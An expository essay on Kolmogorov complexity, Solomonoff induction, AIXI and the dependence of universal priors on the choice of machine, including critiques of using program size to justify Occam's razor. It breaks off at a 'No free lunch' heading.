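# Complexity and intelligence: Solomonoff induction, minimum description length and the limits of arguments from program size

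## Program size as a measure of complexity

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached this idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a general theory of prediction. Kolmogorov wanted to say how much information a single object contains without treating it as one draw from a population of possible objects. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov 1968, the English version of a 1965 paper) gives the example of *War and Peace*, for which it is hard to say what the set of "possible novels" would be or what probabilities its members would have.

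The central question is how the length of a program relates to the power of what it does. The two seem only loosely related, since a few lines of code can print the digits of pi forever. But short programs are scarce. There are only 1,023 strings of zeros and ones shorter than ten bits, so programs that short can produce at most 1,023 different outputs on any given computer. People have drawn large conclusions from this scarcity, some of them about minds. The posts listed on the *Kolmogorov Complexity* page of LessWrong, a discussion forum, include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Complexity and Intelligence" and a 2016 post on whether Kolmogorov complexity limits self-improving AI. Judging such arguments requires some definitions.

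### Machines that run other machines

A theory of program length needs a definition of "program" that does not depend on which computers exist. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. According to *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), he was responding to David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide the truth of any mathematical statement, which nobody could answer without defining "mechanical procedure" precisely.

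A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next state, or an instruction to stop. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which is generally accepted, any calculation that a person or a computer could do by following fixed rules can be done by some Turing machine.

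Every such table can be written as a string of symbols, so one machine can take another machine's table as input. A universal machine reads the table of any machine, along with an input for that machine, and does what that machine would do with the input. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

The halting problem asks for a general method that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes will stop exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. No general method exists, which can be proved by contradiction. If a program H could solve the halting problem, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on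 its own text, and does the opposite. D loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When run on its own text, D would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

### Kolmogorov complexity, and three strings of a million symbols

Fix a universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

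K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

There is no limit on how long the program may take or how much memory it may use.

A string of a million zeros has a tiny K because a short program can print it. The program needs only a loop that prints 0 and the number of times to repeat it. One million takes 20 bits in binary, and the loop's code is the same length whether it prints a thousand zeros or a billion.

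A fixed program can also compute the binary digits of pi to any number of places. To print the first million, it needs only the same 20 bits to specify where to stop, even though a reader who did not know where the digits came from would find no pattern in them. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the zeros and the digits of pi in one class because K grows only with the logarithm of the length for both.

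For the record of a million tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is nearly always an instruction to print followed by the million bits themselves. A biased coin produces a record of intermediate complexity. If it lands heads nine times in ten, Grünwald and Vitányi's formula gives about 0.47 bits a toss, so a million tosses would typically have a complexity near 469,000 bits.

Nobody can be sure that a particular record of fair coin flips has no short program, but a counting argument shows that nearly all such records have none. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^c of the strings can have a program that saves more than c bits. Among records of a million flips, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer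 than one in a million by more than 20.

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, illustrates this with the example of a company advertising software that compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. The claim must be false, because there are too few short files for each original to have its own compressed version. Two different originals would have to share one, and no decompressor could recover both.

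The counting argument also supports the intuition that a million heads in a row is reason to suspect the coin, even though a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other particular sequence of the same length. Unlike most sequences, the run of heads has a short program.

### Changing the machine

The value of K(x) depends on the choice of the fixed machine U. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines, there is a constant C such that their values of K(x) differ by at most C for every string x.

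The proof takes a few lines. Let one machine run Java and the other LISP, as in Grünwald and Vitányi's version, and let p be the shortest Java program that prints x. Someone writes, once, a LISP program that interprets Java. That interpreter followed by p is a LISP program for x, and so

K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + length of the interpreter.

The interpreter's length does not depend on x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, and C is the length of the longer interpreter. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, in which the sender of a compressed file attaches the decompression program in case the recipient lacks it.

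The constant therefore becomes insignificant as strings get longer, but saying that one short string has a complexity of exactly 37 means almost nothing. Kolmogorov guessed that "reasonable" choices of machine would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A later section discusses how much the constant matters.

### Why no program computes K

The Berry paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest number not describable in fewer than twelve words". If the phrase describes a number, then its ten words describe a number that cannot be described in fewer than twelve. In ordinary language, we can resolve the paradox by saying that "describable" is too vague for the phrase to define a number. K is precise, since a description is a program for U, so the contradiction instead refutes the assumption that K is computable.

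No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the routine for K and the search loop together took 10,000 bits, the second program would be only a few dozen bits longer, since it would also have to specify the number one million. It would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer routine for K would not avoid this, because the threshold m can always be raised. Specifying m takes only about log m bits, or twice that in a simple self-delimiting encoding, while the complexity of the printed string must exceed m.

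K can still be approximated from above. One can run all the programs no longer than the "print x" program, one step of each at a time, and record the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x and stopped. This length never increases, and it eventually equals the complexity of x. But a shorter program may still be running, and because the halting problem has no general solution, there is no general way to tell when the recorded length is final. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this situation by quoting the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know." Ordinary compression software gives a cruder upper bound. If gzip shrinks a file to 40 kilobytes, the file's complexity is at most 40 kilobytes plus the length of the decompressor, and it may be far less.

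Lower bounds on complexity are hard to prove. Suppose a formal theory, such as set theory, proves only truths. A program can list its theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than m", then print x. If the theory had such theorems for arbitrarily large m, this search would be a short program for a string of huge complexity, which is the same contradiction as before. So every such theory has a ceiling above which it cannot prove any string complex. This is Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Shen's rough estimate, for natural choices of theory and machine, is that the ceiling is at most 100,000 bits. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000 bits, but set theory cannot prove that it does.

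A solution to the halting problem would make it possible to compute K, by discarding the programs that never stop and running the rest. Researchers are still studying the connection in the other direction. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructed a universal machine for which no program can decide the halting problem in polynomial time, even with access to the full set of incompressible strings. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

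### Programs that mark their own end

Much of what follows gives each program of length L a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. For these weights to behave like probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. If every string of bits counts as a program, the sum is infinite, because the 2^L strings of each length L contribute a total of 1 and there are infinitely many lengths.

The solution is to require self-delimiting programs, which show within themselves where they end, so that no program is the beginning of another. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Leonid Levin and Péter Gács introduced this version of the theory in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, Chaitin pictures a machine that reads its program from a tape filled by tossing a coin for each square. The probability that the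 tape begins with a particular program of length L is 2^-L. No tape can begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other. The events for different programs are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

Putting the length of an n-bit string in front of it, in a form that marks its own end, makes the string self-delimiting. This adds only about 2 log n bits, or about 40 for a million coin tosses. From here on, K is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for a string.

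Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a program made of coin tosses halts, which equals the sum of the weights of all halting programs. Its first n bits are enough to settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. One runs all programs side by side and adds up the weights of those that stop, until the total reaches the value given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never stop, because its weight would push the total above Ω. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the first 10,000 bits of Ω, equivalent to 1,250 characters of plain text, would therefore decide Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. No program computes Ω, and its first n bits can barely be compressed. A program given those bits could find every string of complexity up to n and then print one that is not among them, so the bits must themselves have a complexity close to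 n, and they look random.

### Two meanings of "complex"

Biologists and economists usually call something complex when it has many interacting parts, as a cell or a market does, whereas in algorithmic information theory something is complex when the shortest program that outputs it is long. The difference between these meanings has caused a good deal of confusion. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, his introduction to Kolmogorov's paper in an anthology of complexity science, DeDeo counts the paper among those that outsiders most often misread.

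At Moscow State University, Kolmogorov's department had people guess how literary texts continue, which gives an upper estimate of the complexity of a text for a reader who already knows the language and the style. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter, while letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 32 need 5 bits each. By the measure K, then, a page of such random letters is several times as complex as a page of Tolstoy, and random noise is as complex as anything of its length can be, even though it has no structure.

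Grünwald and Vitányi deal with this by dividing the shortest description into two parts. For a long record of planetary positions, the first part is the law of gravity with its parameters, and the second is the measurement errors. Only the first part is meaningful information. For a million coin tosses, the first part is just "some string of a million bits", and nearly all the length is in the second. For a million zeros, the first part is short and the second is empty. Because K is the total length, an object with a large K may be intricate or merely noisy. K also ignores running time, as Kolmogorov conceded, so an object with a small K may still be hard to make.

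### What program size is used for

Solomonoff used program size to define a prior, a weighting of hypotheses before any data arrive, in which a hypothesis with a program of length L starts with weight 2^-L. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that researchers who want to understand deep learning have recently renewed their interest in this proposal. In statistics, program size suggests preferring the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data together. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle makes this practical by using computable codes in place of the shortest program, which nobody can compute.

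Program size is also used to bound what a program can do. Almost by definition, a program of L bits cannot print a string whose complexity exceeds L, because the program is itself a description of that string. Shen also proves that applying a fixed procedure to a string can raise the string's complexity by at most a constant that depends only on the procedure. Arguments that a short program cannot be very intelligent, or that a program cannot make itself more intelligent without outside help, need the further premise that intelligence is limited in the same way as the complexity of a printed string.

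## How Solomonoff induction predicts from short programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The sequence can be any written record, such as wet and dry days coded as ones and zeros. Bayes' rule fixes how the weights of rival hypotheses change as data arrive, but it does not specify which hypotheses to include or what weights to start from. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed including every program for a universal machine and setting the starting weights by program length. According to Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, Kolmogorov complexity was a by-product of this work on induction.

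In his exploratory 1964 paper, Solomonoff described four models of prediction without showing that they were all equivalent, and he wrote in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Levin gave the theory a precise form around 1970, and Solomonoff published its central theorem in 1978.

### From programs to a probability

The method uses a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, without erasing any. Its programs need not stop, unlike the ones that define K(x). A program that prints an endless sequence amounts to a hypothesis about how the data will continue.

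Each program of length L starts with weight 2^-L. When data come in, every program whose output disagrees with them drops out, and the others keep their weights. The probability of a given next symbol is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing that symbol next. The forecaster never has to pick a single best program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

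Let x be the data so far. The total weight of the programs that fit x is

M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts a program only up to the last bit that the machine needs in order to print x. Otherwise every longer program with the same beginning would add to the total again. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

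where x1 means x followed by a 1. Many texts divide by M(x) instead, which can be larger because some programs print x and then nothing more, a loss of probability that a later section explains.

Hypotheses can also be probabilistic. Write μ(x) for the probability that a hypothesis μ gives to the data x, and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program for μ. The Solomonoff mixture is

ξ(x) = sum of 2^−K(μ) · μ(x) over all hypotheses μ

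where the sum includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approach from below. The starting weights 2^−K(μ) are the universal prior. A hypothesis now loses weight in proportion to how improbable it made the data.

As Hutter explains, ξ and M agree to within a constant factor, so deterministic programs are enough. For example, a deterministic program can begin with an instruction to copy the rest of its input to the output. If that instruction takes 3 bits, a program that uses it to print eight particular symbols takes 11 bits and has weight 2^-11. The probabilistic hypothesis "fair coin", with a starting weight of 2^-3, gives the same symbols a probability of 2^-8, and the product is also 2^-11.

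### Eight symbols and three hypotheses

Suppose the data are 01010101 and there are only three hypotheses, with program lengths invented for the example.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of the data | Weight after the data | Probability that a 1 follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 | 5 bits | 2^-5 | 1 | 2^-5 | 0 |
| B: 01 four times, then all 1s | 12 bits | 2^-12 | 1 | 2^-12 | 1 |
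| C: a fair coin | 3 bits | 2^-3 | 2^-8 | 2^-11 | 1/2 |

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the weight of B plus half the weight of C, divided by the total:

(2^-12 + 2^-12) / (2^-5 + 2^-12 + 2^-11) = 2/131 ≈ 0.015

Before any data, the coin had about 80% of the weight because it has the shortest program. Each symbol then halved the coin's weight, so it equaled the weight of "repeat 01" after two symbols and was 1.5% of the total after eight.

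Hypothesis B fits the first eight symbols as well as A does, but its program is seven bits longer, so its weight is 128 times smaller. The ninth symbol is the first that can change this ratio. If it is a 1, A drops out, B keeps its weight of 2^-12, and the weight of the coin hypothesis falls to the same value. The probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is then 0.75.

The full mixture contains infinitely many programs, including others that print these eight symbols. The program lengths depend on the choice of machine, which the next section discusses.

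### How much the mixture can lose to a rival

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction all come from one property, dominance. For any hypothesis μ with starting weight w(μ), and for any data x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ(x), and none of the other terms is negative.

Dominance limits how much worse the mixture can do than any single hypothesis in it. Log loss charges a predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. That is nothing for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and about 6 bits if a 1 does turn up in the example above. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture and −log₂ μ(x) for the hypothesis. The regret is the difference:

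−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μ(x) = −log₂ [ξ(x) / μ(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(μ)

With the universal prior, −log₂ w(μ) is K(μ). The mixture therefore loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ on any sequence, however long. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds whatever produced the sequence.

In the example, the starting weights add up to 641/4096. Dividing by that total gives "repeat 01" a weight of 128/641, or about 0.2, so the mixture's regret against it can never exceed 2.32 bits. After eight symbols the regret is already 2.29 bits, which is nearly all it can ever be. Predicting with the fair coin alone loses one bit per symbol, so the loss would be 8 bits by then and would keep growing.

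The bound also limits the number of mistakes. Every time the mixture gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit. If a program of L bits prints the whole sequence, this can happen at most L times. For example, if a 1,000-bit program printed the binary digits of pi, the mixture would be wrong or undecided about the next digit at most 1,000 times, even though the digits never end and its input doesn't identify them as digits of pi.

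A different prior could do better for some favoured hypotheses, but according to Hutter, any other computable prior can improve on the universal prior's guarantee by at most a constant, roughly the length of the program that computes the other prior. He also uses a counting argument to rule out any great improvement for most sources, since a predictor that starts with no information about the source must make a number of errors proportional to K(μ).

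### The convergence theorem of 1978

For some years Solomonoff could not show that his predicted probabilities were close to the true ones. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalled that the breakthrough came from a paper by David Willis that a journal asked him to review in 1968. He took about six months to understand it and recommended publication, but the other two reviewers had already rejected it. Willis had made Solomonoff's system rigorous and proved that the ratio of true to estimated probability approaches one on average, which still allowed individual estimates to be far off. Solomonoff improved on this result.

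The theorem supposes that some source μ generates the data, possibly at random, and that μ is computable. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the true probability of a 1, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole endless sequence and average over the sequences that μ might produce. The result is at most

½ · K(μ) · ln 2 ≈ 0.35 · K(μ)

up to an additive constant that depends on the machine. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, states the bound for the normalised predictor, the one that divides by M(x0) + M(x1).

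Some authors, such as Li and Teng (2026) in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a constant twice as large because they add up the squared differences for every possible next symbol. With two symbols, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 is also an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 0, so the total doubles and the bound becomes K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.69 · K(μ).

The proof starts from the fact that the regret against μ, averaged over the sequences that μ produces, is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) · ln 2 in units of the natural logarithm. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the expected regret at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Adding up the steps gives the theorem.

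If the source has a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 350. An error of 0.1 in a probability contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the mixture can be off by that much or more on at most about 35,000 occasions on average in an infinite sequence. Because the bound is finite, the estimates converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. As *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* points out, this means they converge on almost all sequences the source could produce.

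Solomonoff concluded that the errors at individual symbols must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols so far. This is right for nearly all positions, but a finite total error still allows larger errors at increasingly rare positions, and Hutter shows that they occur. After n ones in a row, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−K(n). For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it is larger for a number like 2^20, which has a very short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, the predictor gives the sun a higher chance of failing to rise on day 1,048,576 than on an unremarkable day nearby. Hutter admits that this looks odd but not completely absurd, since people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason.

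### What the theorem assumes about the world

The theorem assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the source gives to each next symbol. It does not assume that nature is simple, so it also covers a source whose shortest program takes a billion bits, with an error allowance of about 350 million. With only a million symbols of data, that guarantee is uninformative, because the squared error is at most 1 per symbol and so cannot total more than a million.

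The source may also change its behaviour over time. Solomonoff imagined a predictor that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then given questions about linguistics, where no one would expect the errors to stay small. The theorem still holds, because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra, so K(μ) and the permitted total error are larger. A run of good predictions therefore does not guarantee that the next one will be good.

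For other data the bound is far too loose. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The theorem allows about a million errors, yet anyone who has seen the picture a few times expects it to appear again. Hutter gives a sharper bound on future errors, which depends on the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the past data. After the first picture, that number is a small constant.

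The mixture can predict well even when the true probabilities are not computable. For example, a coin's chance of heads may be a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule estimates that chance as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), and the estimate approaches the true value as the number of tosses grows. Because the rule is a computable predictor, the regret bound applies, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of a short program. Hutter shows more generally that the mixture does well in the long run wherever some computable predictor does.

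### Claims to have solved the problem of induction

The problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, is the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Some researchers believe that Solomonoff answered it. Sterkenburg quotes Li and Vitányi's suggestion, in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, that the theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". Sterkenburg also quotes a 2024 paper in which Grau-Moya and colleagues write that it "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Hutter argues that it solves the problem but concedes that the method "has to be compromised in practice". Writing alone, Vitányi makes the narrower claim that Solomonoff's results "partially resolve" the question of where a valid prior should come from, and he adds that nobody can compute the universal prior.

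Part of Hutter's case is that the universal prior removes difficulties that troubled earlier Bayesian theories. Laplace started by treating every possible chance of sunrise as equally likely. Taking the world to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, he put the probability that the sun would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. On the same assumptions, the probability that the sun will keep rising for another 5,000 years is only about one half, and the probability that it will always rise is zero, however many sunrises anyone has seen. "All ravens are black" also gets probability zero, however many black ravens anyone has seen. Under the universal prior, a short program that prints 1 for ever has positive weight from the start, so a long run of ones can make it nearly certain that the ones will never stop.

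Hutter applies the same idea to theories that scientists invent after the evidence is in. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and Bayesians have found it hard to say what prior a new theory should get when the evidence for it is old. The universal prior of a theory depends only on the length of its program, so it doesn't matter when someone thought of the theory. Patching a theory to fit the data lengthens its program and so lowers its prior.

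These are advantages over Laplace's prior, but they do not solve Hume's problem of induction. The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. Hutter considers this assumption safe because nobody has found a physical system that violates it. But this argument generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the kind of inference Hume questioned.

The regret bound requires no assumption about nature, and Sterkenburg explores whether it could support a more modest claim. He compares this approach to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but that it may be possible to prove it succeeds if any method does. If people can only use computable methods of prediction, the mixture does nearly as well on any sequence as the best method they could use. This still gives no reason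 to expect that any method will do well. The argument also compares computable methods with a mixture that is not itself computable. A later section discusses this objection.

### AIXI

Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with an agent called AIXI. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* presents it as an optimal learner for an arbitrary unknown environment. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI gives each program of length L the weight 2^-L and drops the programs that contradict the history so far. It then finds the plan with the highest total reward up to some fixed time, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. A plan can make later actions depend on later observations. AIXI takes the first action of the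 plan and repeats the calculation after the next observation. The error bounds for prediction cover only the observations that follow the actions AIXI takes, so they do not ensure that it learns what an untried action would have brought. AIXI cannot be computed either, and the section on running time describes a version with a time limit.

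## The choice of programming language and the case for Occam's razor

The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose someone fixes two machines in advance, and interpreters of 10,000 bits translate between them. The two values of K then differ by at most 0.01 bits per symbol for a string of a million symbols, and by at most 0.00001 for a billion. The difference per symbol therefore shrinks toward zero as the data grow. But if someone picks the machines after the string is given, the difference, as Sterkenburg puts it, "can be literally anything".

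### A random string with a one-bit program

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a simple example. Suppose we toss a coin a million times, call the record s, and build a new machine from an ordinary universal machine. If the program is the single bit 0, the new machine prints s and stops. If the program begins with a 1, the new machine skips the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.

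The new machine is universal, since it can run any program for the ordinary machine with one extra bit added. It also prints s from a one-bit program, while the ordinary machine almost certainly needs about a million bits. This doesn't violate the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain s, so the constant for this pair of machines is also about a million bits. Müller thinks that the ordinary machine gives the better answer, but the theory provides no reason to prefer it, since all universal machines are equivalent under the theory.

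The same trick can reverse a prediction. In the earlier example with the data 01010101, the probability that a 1 came next was about 0.015. A new machine could run the hypothesis "01 four times, then all 1s" when given the program 0, and run each old program when given that program with a 1 added to the front. The favoured hypothesis then starts with a weight of 1/2, and the others have half their old weights. After the same eight symbols, the probability that a 1 comes next is 0.97.

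If the next symbol is a 0, the mistake adds about 5 bits of log loss, but the favoured hypothesis is ruled out and the two machines make the same predictions from then on. Total regret against "repeat 01" cannot exceed 5.21 bits, compared with 2.32 bits on the old machine. A bad choice of machine can therefore add only a limited amount of prediction loss, but the limit may be a million bits, which is too large to be a useful guarantee for someone with only a thousand symbols of data.

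When the source is computable, predictors built on different machines converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and therefore to one another. On some other sequences, their predictions never converge to one another. Computable approximations of these predictors may fail to converge to one another even when the source is computable. Neth bases an objection to the whole approach on this problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

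### Bad priors for an agent that acts

A badly chosen starting weight can do permanent damage to the agent AIXI, because AIXI may never try the actions whose results would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and choose any computable policy, a rule that fixes what to do after each possible history, such as "always pull lever A". They then define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the agent first departs from it, every reward is 0. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This prior still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so it counts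 as universal.

While the agent pulls lever A, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore never moves any weight from one to the other, and the punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. A departure earns nothing there and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so

expected reward of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

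Under what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, AIXI will pull lever A as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so, even if lever B would give a reward of 1 every time. AIXI does learn to predict what follows its own actions, so it would eventually leave a lever that gave no reward, but it may never leave one that gives a small reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

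These results also affect Legg–Hutter intelligence, a proposed definition of intelligence as an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the same machine defines both the agent and the test. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and for some choice of test machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

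Another supposed merit of AIXI is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property when the environments include all computable ones. For any policy and any rival, some environment gives a high reward for the policy's choice at the point where the two first differ and no reward for the rival's.

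With extra exploration, an agent called BayesExp approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior. But it must explore by taking actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once it is stuck, the best achievable reward is whatever the trap allows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true.

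### The search for a natural machine

Machines with built-in million-bit strings or punishments seem contrived, so several researchers have looked for a rule that would exclude them. One proposed rule accepts a machine only if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine, and perhaps only if the reference machine also has a short interpreter on it. This excludes Müller's example, whose interpreter contains a million random bits. But as Leike and Hutter point out, the choice of reference machine is itself arbitrary.

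Requiring interpreters to be short doesn't exclude dogmatic priors either. According to Leike and Hutter's estimates, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, all of which are short when the policy is "always pull lever A".

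Müller tried to derive weights for universal machines from how often random input makes one machine behave like another. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. In his example, a contrived machine turns into the ordinary machine as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary machine turns into the contrived one only if it reads a particular sequence of about a million bits. Repeating the one-bit step gives a random walk over universal machines. Müller hoped that the walk would spend a definite long-run share of its time at each machine, with tiny shares for contrived machines. These shares, called a stationary distribution, could then serve as the weights.

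He proved that no stationary distribution exists. There is an endless chain of universal machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk has a positive chance of entering the chain and never coming back. Some restricted sets of machines do have stationary distributions. But if a set has one, so does every set made from it by a computable relabelling of the outputs, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original labels.

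Müller takes this to mean that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. For example, a record of the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the two records may differ in complexity. His theorems cover only his own construction, so the wider claim is an argument by analogy, though a good one. The claim doesn't rule out choosing a machine for reasons outside the theory, such as what is already known about the subject. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff came to a similar view, regarding the choice of machine as an unavoidable and subjective way of supplying prior information.

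### Does Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor?

Few people object to Occam's razor as a practical habit, since simple hypotheses are easier to use, but it is harder to say whether they are also more likely to lead to the truth. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity" and describes science as the application of Occam's razor.

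In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) sets out the argument he finds in much of this literature. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, because they give more weight to shorter programs. The convergence theorem proves that these predictors are reliable. Therefore predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

He objects that the same predictors can be described without mentioning program length. Any computable rule can assign weights to the hypotheses in the Solomonoff mixture, provided that every weight is positive and the weights add up to no more than 1. The resulting mixtures are exactly the ones that universal machines produce when they run random programs. Generating the programs with a biased coin gives the same class of predictors, even though a longer program can then have more weight than a shorter one. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a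 program of ten 1s has a weight of 0.35 and a program of two 0s has a weight of 0.01.

The proof of convergence uses dominance, not simplicity. Dominance requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. For example, suppose we list the hypotheses in any order and give the nth a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights add up to 1, and the mixture's regret against the nth hypothesis is at most log₂(n(n + 1)) bits. For the thousandth hypothesis, this bound is about 20 bits, however long its program is.

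Sterkenburg concludes that the real assumption is effectiveness, meaning that some program can compute the source's probabilities or at least approach them from below. The theorem then shows that a predictor that assumes an effective source does well if the source is effective. In his 2026 restatement, he adds that it is unclear what Occam's razor contributes to the explanation.

Defenders can reply that any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must have a preference of this kind. Its weights add up to at most 1, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of a thousandth or more. However one numbers the hypotheses, the weights must shrink towards zero, so the prior must eventually favour low numbers over high ones. Ordering hypotheses by program length is at least a principled way to number them, because it does not depend on the subject matter.

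Hutter's comparison of priors strengthens the reply. A computable prior can improve on the universal prior's guarantee by only a constant, so it cannot give much weight to a hypothesis whose shortest program is much longer than the prior's own. But I think Sterkenburg's objection survives. The constant may be a million bits, as it is for a prior that favours Müller's random string. There is also no minimum weight, so a prior may give a simple hypothesis hardly any. Most importantly, the weights have to shrink because their sum is finite, and this is no evidence that simple hypotheses are true.

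The advice to prefer simplicity is also hard to apply to predictors that people can build. Any such predictor corresponds to a code in which data it gives probability p take about −log₂ p bits, so every predictor gives higher probability to data that are short in its own code. Sterkenburg argues that the advice therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies which codes are legitimate. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2023) find that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, but they regard the philosophical question as still open.

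### No free lunch

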